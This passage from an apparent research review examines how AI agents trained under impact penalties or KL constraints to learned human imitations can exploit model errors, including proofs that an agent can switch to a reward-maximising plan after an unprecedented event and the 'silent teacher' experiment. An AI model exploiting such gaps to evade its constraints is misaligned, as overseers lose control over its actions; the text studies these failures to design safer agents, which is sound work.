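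*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a wrong prior matters. In their simulations, shrinking removed the selection bias completely when the prior was right. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior assumed, shrinking did worse than no correction. The researchers also tested the method on 167 product experiments that Meta had run twice. Ordinary shrinking brought the first result about 12% closer to the second, and a version that barely adjusts extreme results brought it 21% closer.

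That version suits product experiments, where an extreme result is often a real effect. It would suit an impact penalty badly if the agent had searched thousands of plans for a low impact estimate, because an extremely low one would then probably be a mistake. Designers can try to estimate the error from how much several models (an ensemble) disagree, but that error estimate has to be accurate for the plans the agent finds, and optimisation changes which plans those are.

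### Misled agents and better-informed agents

Everything so far applies to an agent that plans with the same faulty human model that the penalty uses. Such an agent cannot distinguish a harmless plan from a harmful one whose impact the model happens to underestimate, because both have the same predicted impact, so selecting for low predicted impact is enough to mislead it.

Using the same human model to plan and to measure impact gives some protection. Suppose an agent sells subscriptions and the model wrongly predicts that customers never respond to pressure. The agent then forecasts that pressuring customers would have no impact and bring no extra sales, so it has no reason to do it.

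An agent that learns from real sales doesn't have this protection. It tries some pressure, the sales come in, and the penalty stays at zero because the human model still predicts no reaction. Training then reinforces the pressure. After enough trials, the agent's behaviour reflects the errors in the penalty, at least the profitable ones.

An agent whose human model is better than the penalty's can find such plans without trial and error. It can forecast the sales correctly and, if it can also predict the penalty, search for plans that combine high reward with a low penalty. It doesn't need to value the impact itself. Many profitable plans work by changing what people do, so this search will tend to find plans whose impact the penalty misses. Improving the agent without improving the penalty's model therefore makes the problem worse, while improving a model they share reduces the errors of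 both.

### How small errors grow over a rollout

An error with a standard deviation of 0.2 may itself have grown from much smaller ones, because a rollout feeds the results of each prediction back into the human model. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the same loop for programs that imitate an expert in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a wrong action at each step in the situations the expert encounters. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the program's total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each, and can spoil up to $T$ later steps by leading to situations the expert never showed.

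*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes when a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own prediction of the previous item. With an error rate of 1% and 52 steps, one for each week of a year, the formula gives about 10 mistakes. If the program received the correct previous item every time, it would average about half a mistake.

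The gap between the program's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert could quickly recover from a wrong action and the program is about as accurate in the situations its own mistakes lead to as in those the expert encounters. Ross and colleagues get that accuracy by letting the program act, asking the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and retraining it on the answers. A human model trained only on old records gets no such correction. By analogy, suppose the model wrongly predicts that an office worker skips one report. The error matters little if the records include workers who fell behind and the model correctly predicts that the worker catches up the next week. It matters more if the simulated worker keeps skipping reports.

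Later work shows that errors can grow either more slowly or faster than quadratically with the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the error of behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic loss need not grow with task length if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse. Their proof assumes that the model can reproduce the expert exactly, which no model of real people can be expected to do. Without that assumption, this kind of training can do worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to task length, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*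 (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to press a brake.

A long rollout can also reach situations that are impossible in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a learned model of a shooting game that generates screens the game can never show. A reward function could be perfectly accurate on every real screen and still assign any value to these. Similarly, a deviation measure that is accurate on real offices may happen to give a low number for an impossible one.

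Compounding widens the spread of the errors but doesn't by itself make impact look small, since the errors could go in either direction. Impact looks small because the optimiser selects the lowest estimate, which is lower when the spread is wider. If a longer rollout doubled the standard deviation in the first example from 0.2 to 0.4, the lowest of 100 estimates would average about zero.

The theorems also understate the difficulty, because $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in recorded situations. In imitation learning, only the imitator's own mistakes lead to unrecorded situations. Here the agent's actions do too, and each round of training can change its policy and therefore the situations people face. The error rate per step may then rise well above $\varepsilon$. This affects the action branch most, since a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start stays close to the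 old records.

### How accurate does the human model need to be?

A more hopeful result comes from reward inference, where a program works out what people want from what they do. This also depends on a human model, one of how people act given their goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if that model is slightly wrong. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which reflects how strongly one probability distribution favours outcomes that are unlikely under another.

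Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, the inferred reward can be far off even if the human model is arbitrarily close to real behaviour in every situation. The worst case in their proof is a person who behaves as the model predicts except for narrow spikes of probability at exactly the actions in the data. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their positive result excludes people like this by assuming that the logarithm of an action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Then

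$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters, $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the modelled and real behaviour, and $c$ measures how strong the concavity is. The average on the right runs over the situations $w^*$ that real people visit. A model twice as accurate by this measure halves the bound. Experiments with simulated biases agreed, as did one based on 10 people playing a moon-landing game: as the assumed model moved towards a clone of the players, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sudden jumps.

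Neither result transfers directly to impact penalties. The pessimistic one depends on inferring goals from actions, whereas a penalty uses its human model to predict actions. If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, and the rest of the simulation is correct, standard inequalities limit the error in any outcome's probability over $T$ steps to $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$. For a divergence of 0.0001 and 52 steps, that is about 5 percentage points, whatever plan the agent picks, so a human model that was accurate in every situation would leave the agent little to exploit.

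However, nobody can check a model in every situation. Designers can measure its average error in the situations on record, which is the kind of average used in the optimistic result, but an agent can make those situations rare. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their setting. They bound the error in the inferred reward but not the harm from optimising it in a new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors and a designer may not know in advance which one the agent will face.

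## Is an agent safe if it must stay close to a learned imitation of people?

A designer can also use a human model as a standard for the agent's actions. The agent still pursues reward, but it must act roughly as the model predicts a trusted person would in its place. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this constraint can fail when the standard is a learned imitation of the person instead of the actual person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make the same claims in the version published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

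Requiring an agent to act like a person guards against different harms than an impact penalty does, because it restricts actions regardless of their effects. It would hardly have discouraged Ana's assistant from switching on the summary feature that did the damage, since any office worker might have done the same. The rule works better against actions no trusted person would take, such as forging Ana's signature on a review. The people being imitated don't have to be trustworthy in every respect, as long as they would never cause the particular outcomes the designer fears.

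### The KL constraint

Researchers call the imitation the base policy. For a chatbot, it is usually an earlier version of the same language model, from before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard training objective, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \beta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

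Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\beta$ is the base policy, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over everything the agent might do. A term is large if the agent often does something that the base policy makes unlikely, and infinite if the base policy gives it a probability of zero. With natural logarithms, the sum is measured in nats.

Cohen and colleagues study a hard limit in place of the penalty. The agent must stay within a KL budget for its whole lifetime, whatever it observes. If the base policy would show some behaviour with probability $p$, an agent can make that behaviour certain by using $\ln(1/p)$ of its budget. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent guarantee any behaviour that the base policy would show at least once in about 22,000 attempts. With 20 nats, the threshold falls to once in about 485 million.

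The constraint helps in practice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used this penalty, but that is no longer true. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models that leave it out.

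### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Suppose Ana never approves a safety report unread, but a model trained on her records gives her a 1% chance of doing so. The model is excellent by the usual measure, since the divergence from Ana to the model is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the divergence from the agent to Ana is infinite, because the agent approves 1% of reports unread, which Ana never does.

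With ordinary distances this could not happen. The triangle inequality guarantees that two points close to a third are also close to each other, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen and colleagues show this with yes-or-no choices, written $\text{Bern}(p)$ for a choice that comes out "yes" with probability $p$. Let the trusted person be $\text{Bern}(0)$, and let the base policy and the agent both be $\text{Bern}(\varepsilon/2)$, for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1. Then

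$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\Vert\,\text{base}) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\Vert\,\text{base}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\Vert\,\text{person}) = \infty$$

The divergence between two distributions depends on their order. Behaviour cloning reduces the divergence from the person to the model, and its loss barely penalises a model for giving a little probability to things people never do. The agent's constraint measures the divergence from the agent to the model, so those small probabilities determine which of those things the agent can do. If the model gives a 1% probability to approving a particular report unread, an agent that does so with certainty has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

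More records of Ana would presumably shrink the 1%. The paper's main theorem concerns errors that more records don't shrink.

### After something unprecedented

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that uses Bayes' rule. It starts with every computer program that could be generating the person's behaviour and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, so each extra bit of code halves the weight. It then raises the weights of programs that predicted the recorded actions well and lowers the others. Its forecast of the next action is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts. This is a form of Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run in full. Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded learning, because a failure that occurs even there may also occur in real systems as they improve.

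Now suppose Ana's company introduces new reporting software, and an agent that reviews reports in her place earns reward for each approval. For any program that predicts Ana well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the new software appears, and from then on predicts whatever action would earn the most reward. Since the software has never appeared before, the two programs make identical predictions about everything in the records, so no amount of evidence from those records can favour one over the other.

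If the additional instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Every program has a longer twin like this, so the twins together hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Once the software appears, they all predict the same reward-maximising plan. The imitator must therefore give that plan at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability it would have if the agent simply followed it, and the divergence from the plan to the imitation is less than $\Delta$ bits. In symbols,

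$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \;\text{ bits}$$

where $\xi$ is the imitator, $\pi^*$ is a plan whose expected reward exceeds a target $v$ just below the maximum, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something. $K(U)$ is for computing the reward and $K(E)$ is for recognising the unprecedented event. The third term is for a number that tells the search when to stop, the target multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself.

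This bound doesn't depend on what Ana would really do with the new software or on how long the plan runs. The agent uses its budget only once, when it switches. It can also wait for a suitable event, because imitating the base policy until then uses none of the budget.

The size of $\Delta$ depends on $d$, which Cohen and colleagues call small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. But even compact code for that could run to a thousand bits, or 693 nats. A very tight lifetime budget would still rule the plan out, but a budget that grows with use would eventually allow it. At 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word), an agent would accumulate an allowance of 693 nats in about 69,000 tokens.

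The theorem also doesn't show that the plan is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from earlier work, including a result that reward-maximising policies tend to seek power and an argument that a capable agent could secure its reward by taking control of whatever delivers it. If the reward were designed so that maximising it did no harm, a plan that reached the maximum while staying close to the imitation would be welcome.

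Only part of the argument applies to impact penalties. They share the problem that records from before an event cannot distinguish between models of people that differ only after it, so an impact estimate for the new situation depends on the model's built-in assumptions. But the KL constraint is logarithmic, so a behaviour to which the imitation assigns a probability of one in a million adds only about 14 nats to the KL divergence. An impact penalty that averages over possible human models is much less sensitive to unlikely ones. If a model with a weight of one in a million wrongly predicts no impact, it lowers the estimate by only about a millionth. To get a low estimate, the agent has to find a situation in which models with most of the weight wrongly predict little impact.

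### More data, or another measure of distance

In the theorem, additional records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Once the new software appears in the records, the imitator has seen how Ana behaves with it, and the agent needs some other event that has never happened. If all the simple ones have happened, the next will take longer to describe, so $K(E)$ will be larger and the agent will have to depart further from the imitation to make the switch.

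Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data increases, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Eventually it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the amount of data, or even the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof only needs events of the form "step $T$ is reached". Each is unprecedented when it first happens, and some enormous values of $T$, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. The budget that a designer can safely allow therefore rises just as slowly with more training data.

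This statement is about the long run and includes no figure for a training set of realistic size. As a practical parallel, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The constraint could use total variation distance instead of KL divergence, but this would still let the agent do things Ana would never do. Total variation distance adds up how much the two policies' probabilities differ. Moving 5 percentage points of probability adds the same amount to the distance whether the agent moves them to something Ana does every day or to something she would never do, so the agent will move them to whatever earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that with such a constraint, the agent takes an action more often than the base policy does only if that action maximises reward, even if the base policy is a perfect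 copy of the trusted person.

A KL constraint works much better when the imitation is a perfect copy of the person. Anything the person would never do has zero probability in the copy, so an agent with a finite KL budget can't do it. The problem arises when the imitation gives some probability to nearly everything.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model. Their base policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which only predicts text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model, DistilBERT, rated each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received the rating as its reward. The conversation stopped at 256 tokens, so shorter messages left room for more replies and more reward.

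The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. (Armstrong and Levinstein had warned of a similar jump when a designer gradually lowers the weight of an impact penalty.) The researchers therefore built the limit into the agent's network, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

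With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, DistilBERT rated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and the conversation had room for many such replies. The first few silences used many nats, but once silence was the established pattern, Mixtral gave it a high probability and continuing used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies, which again used nats mostly just once. Ten nats were too few for the new spacing or uninterrupted silence, but the agent used nearly all of them to move the conversation in that direction.

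GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the teacher with the smaller budget, treating the unmodified base model as having a budget of zero.

| | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats over 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

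The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. This did not make the agent behave more like the base model. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because a longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

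The agent may have been further from real people than from Mixtral. With a budget of 10 nats, it could show only behaviour that Mixtral would produce at least once in about 22,000 conversations, or a mixture of such behaviours. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted those conversations. The experiment also had few runs, with three at the larger budget and four at the smaller one. The researchers discarded one of those four because its agent had learned to earn much less than the others.

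The experiment doesn't test a central step of the theory. In the theorem, a harmful plan can stay close to the imitation because "maximise the reward" is a short program, however complicated the resulting behaviour. Silence is simple behaviour whether or not it is rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can stay close to a language model while behaving in a simple way that people rarely would, but it doesn't show that the agent could stay close while carrying out an elaborate scheme. The agent also began to fall silent at the start, rather than waiting for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and their training were too weak to test the theory directly.

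A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, compared the silent teacher to adversarial images that a classifier mislabels. The commenter suggested measuring divergence at several scales, such as on a summary of the conversation as well as on its individual tokens. The summary "the teacher said nothing for the whole lesson" might look much less likely than any single silence, but the commenter said this would need testing.

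### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is the imitator proposed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

Suppose three equally plausible models of Ana make the following predictions about a report that arrives in the new software.

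| | Opens it | Asks its author a question | Approves it unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Lowest | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' probabilities, so an agent could approve the report unread with a penalty of about 2.5 nats. If the imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any model gives each action, the penalty is infinite. These lowest probabilities add up to 0.80, so the imitator asks Ana for help with the remaining probability of 0.20.

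In general, the pessimistic imitator is

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha(h)} \nu(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\mathcal{M}_\alpha(h)$ is the set of plausible models. To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. A model qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

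The guarantee has two parts. Let $\mu$ be the person's true policy and $w(\mu)$ its prior weight. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\,w(\mu)$, then with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ the true policy never drops out of the plausible set. And as long as it stays in, no action can have a higher probability under the imitator than under the true policy, because the imitator uses the minimum. It follows that

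$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \mu)$$

for every policy $\pi$ the agent might adopt. An agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitation also stays within it relative to the real person, which is exactly what the ordinary imitation could not promise. If Ana would never approve a report unread, neither will the agent, even in software nobody has used before.

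**How often it asks.** An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\mu)} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must eventually fall towards zero. But the bound is so loose that it says little about any real deployment. With two actions, a prior weight of one in a million and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-8}$, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{31}$. The proof also covers an imitator that draws its actions from $\nu_\alpha$. An agent that pursues reward might enter unfamiliar situations more often.

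The results in their toy example were far better than the bound. An imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it began with about half a million possible models of her judgement. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't fit their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also give an encouraging theoretical result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They prove that, in settings where some mistakes are irreversible, their algorithm's shortfall in reward and number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it has been running.

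The guarantee assumes that the true policy is among the models the imitator considers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, because there will always be some mismatch between a person and a computational model of them. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. They also have no general guidance on how to estimate $w(\mu)$, even though a designer has to set $\alpha$ well below it without knowing its value.

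Even if the assumptions hold, the agent may be unable to do much. The plausible models might disagree so completely that every action has zero probability under at least one of them. The agent can then only stop and ask, which requires someone who is available and knows the answer.

That last condition was the main objection on the LessWrong post. One commenter wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards tell you enough to judge a new situation, past behaviour probably tells you what normal behaviour there would be. The answer was that judgements of outcomes generalise further than past behaviour does. A person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of the objection. They aim for an agent that is moderately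 superhuman and not catastrophic, and they say that keeping it from radically inhuman behaviour could limit what it achieves.

### Approximating the remedy

Nobody yet knows how to compute a useful version of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They mention that an ensemble might stand in for the plausible set, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

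The table for Ana shows why. If the designer trained only Models 2 and 3, the lowest probability of approving a report unread would be 0.05 instead of zero, and the agent could do it with a divergence of 3 nats from the imitation. The guarantee depends on including the one model that is right about Ana, and the designer couldn't tell from the other two that it was missing.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that does run on existing models. A program draws a candidate output from one of several models at random and computes how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these likelihoods divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after $R$ attempts, it gives no output. The paper proves that the risk of an unsafe output is at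 most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even though the program doesn't know which models those are.

With $s = 1$, the method favours the same actions as the pessimistic imitator, and with the three models of Ana it would accept 80% of candidates. The true policy doesn't need to be among the models, but at least $s$ of them must be safe for the guarantee to be of much use, and their output distributions must overlap. Two harmless language models may word their answers so differently that the method almost always abstains, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. The method only samples outputs and doesn't pursue a reward. Its guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over many interactions.

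Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL constraint and use the effect of unprecedented events to make the agent safer. Their agent has a Bayesian model of the world rather than of a person. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a terrible reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new. When something unprecedented happens, its model can't rule out programs in which the terrible reward follows, for the same reason that the imitator couldn't rule out programs in which Ana starts maximising reward. The agent's expected reward drops, and if it falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

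Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, for some constant $C$, the agent's own policy never triggers the event $E$ before a mentor has. Each additional bit in the description of a catastrophe therefore requires doubling $L$, which makes the agent more conservative about everything else. The mentors act less and less often over time, and the agent learns to do at least about as well as the best of them. This agent, too, is impossible to compute exactly, and no one has yet tested it in experiments. It can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

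## What happens when an agent trained with simulated people meets real ones?

Several research groups have trained agents with simulated people and then tested the agents with real people or different simulators. The agents earned reward for cooking soup, helping with writing or changing a customer's order. They had no impact penalty, but their reward depended on how a human model behaved, as an estimate of impact would.

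An agent may do poorly with real people because it exploited errors in its human model, or only because it learned to handle one kind of partner, which is a failure to transfer. Strong evidence for exploitation would be a particular behaviour that earns reward with the simulator but gets a different response from real people. Weaker evidence would be a simulated score that stays high while further training makes the agent worse with every other partner.

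### Cooking with a stranger

When Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked in 2019, agents trained by playing only against copies of themselves were already doing well against human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota. Carroll and colleagues suspected that training without people did no harm only because these games were competitive.

In a competitive game, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In one example, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees 3 points, the opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the same approach means planning for the best case. The agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest score available. An impact estimate that relies on a single best guess about people has the same weakness.

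In the simplified Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. The researchers designed most of the five kitchens to make coordination hard, for example with narrow spaces where the cooks collide. They split the 16 or so recorded games for each kitchen into two groups and trained a cloned model on each. One model was the training partner. The other, the proxy, stood in for a real person in the tests, so an agent could not do well just by fitting its training partner's quirks.

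Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning with the cloned partner, another with copies of itself (self-play), and others in a small population that played with one another. They also tested the clone itself as the agent. The self-play and population agents did very well with the partners they had trained with, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone, which only imitates. The agent trained with the clone did much better, though not as well as an agent trained directly with the proxy. Those two agents differed only in the model they trained with, so the gap between them shows how much the clone's inaccuracy reduced performance.

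The cost was much higher for an agent that planned ahead instead of learning by trial and error. When this planner used the clone to predict the proxy, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both human models came from the same pool of players, but the planner's predictions still failed. (To keep the computation manageable, the researchers had made every player deterministic, so no random move could break a loop.)

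Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained agents. The agent trained with the clone earned more than both others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than either. The clone was a very poor model of people in the two kitchens with the hardest joint strategies, which probably explains why training with it helped less there.

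The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play and population agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if somebody was standing in the way. People learned this and moved out of the way. The human proxy did not learn during a game, so it made these agents look worse than they were with people. An error in a human model can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better.

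Some participants also behaved in ways that the recordings gave no reason to expect. They knew that their partner was an AI, and many mostly watched it or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. The researchers removed 41 games, including these. When they put the games back, the advantage over self-play narrowly lost statistical significance (p = 0.06). This is a problem for any human model built from records of people dealing with other people, because the presence of an AI may itself change how people behave.

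These results show a failure to transfer, mainly by the agents that had no human model, and even a crude model was better than none. The behavior closest to exploitation came from agents that trained with a competent clone from the start. In most kitchens, they tended to let the clone do the cooking and never became good players, so the researchers began the training with self-play instead. But a real partner might well have done the cooking too, so the reward didn't depend on an error in the model. Carroll and colleagues warned that cloned models are prone to "distributional shift that reinforcement learning will exploit", but they offered this as a reason to build better models and did not test it.

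They raised another explanation for their result. The clone acted more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent that trained with it may have benefited from seeing more varied situations, whether or not the clone resembled people. They thought this unlikely, because population training should also have added variety and didn't help, but they couldn't rule it out.

### Partners who do something odd

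A good average score can hide bad failures in rare situations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for cases that are likely to break a program. They wrote tests for ten kinds of unusual situation in Overcooked, choosing situations in which the right response would be obvious to a person. In one, the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's work. In another, the partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent should step aside. In others, the counters are cluttered with objects or the agent is holding something useless.

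None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-written program that plans its tasks and can take its partner into account scored 86% on unusual kitchens and 95% on unusual partners. It scored 75% on the tests that require remembering what the partner has been doing, even though it had almost no memory.

Knott and colleagues compared these scores with a more usual measure, the average reward with 20 simulated partners the agents had not trained with. The two measures often disagreed. Starting some training games from situations in the human recordings made agents more robust on the tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. A designer who looked only at average reward would have had no reason to keep the change.

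Training agents with a mixture of clones and hand-written partners had the opposite effect. Average reward rose significantly compared with training on clones alone, while the test scores stayed about the same. Knott and colleagues think this is probably because the 20 partners used to measure average reward were the same kind of mixture. If so, the higher average mostly reflected a closer match between those partners and the ones used in training.

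Testing with real people doesn't fully solve this problem, since a study of ordinary size will include few or none of the rare cases. When the researchers tried it, differences between players obscured the results. The published tests use only simulated partners, and they again show a failure to transfer. In Overcooked, an agent has no reason to seek out the situations it handles badly, because it earns less reward there. But an impact penalty can give an agent a reason to seek out situations where the human model fails.

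### Chatbots that practise on other chatbots

Developers now train many assistants with a user simulator, a human model that plays the user in a conversation and is usually a language model instructed to act like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulator matters to real users. They trained several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator.

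The main simulators all started from the same language model, which had 14 billion parameters. The simplest was given a goal and instructed to play a typical user, who makes occasional mistakes and doesn't put in much effort. The researchers made the most realistic one by fine-tuning the model to produce the user's next message, using about 269,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns. Two other language models then graded the assistant's work, and the average of their grades was the assistant's reward.

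The researchers also paired each trained assistant with simulators it had not encountered in training, including a second one fine-tuned on later conversations with newer models. The table gives the average grades, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
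| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the role-player had gained 20 points in simulation, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained assistant. It won 50.6% of their comparisons, with a 95% interval from 46.5% to 54.9%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-player.

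The graders were the same throughout, so the difference between the two trained assistants must come from the simulators. It is harder to explain why the 20-point gain from training with the role-player didn't show up in people's choices. The assistant trained with the role-player also gained 12 points when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator, and people's choices didn't reflect that gain either. The graders may have rewarded qualities that people don't care about, in which case the role-player is only part of the cause. The result may also be specific to writing. On WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations with real users, the same assistant beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, a small but real improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time.

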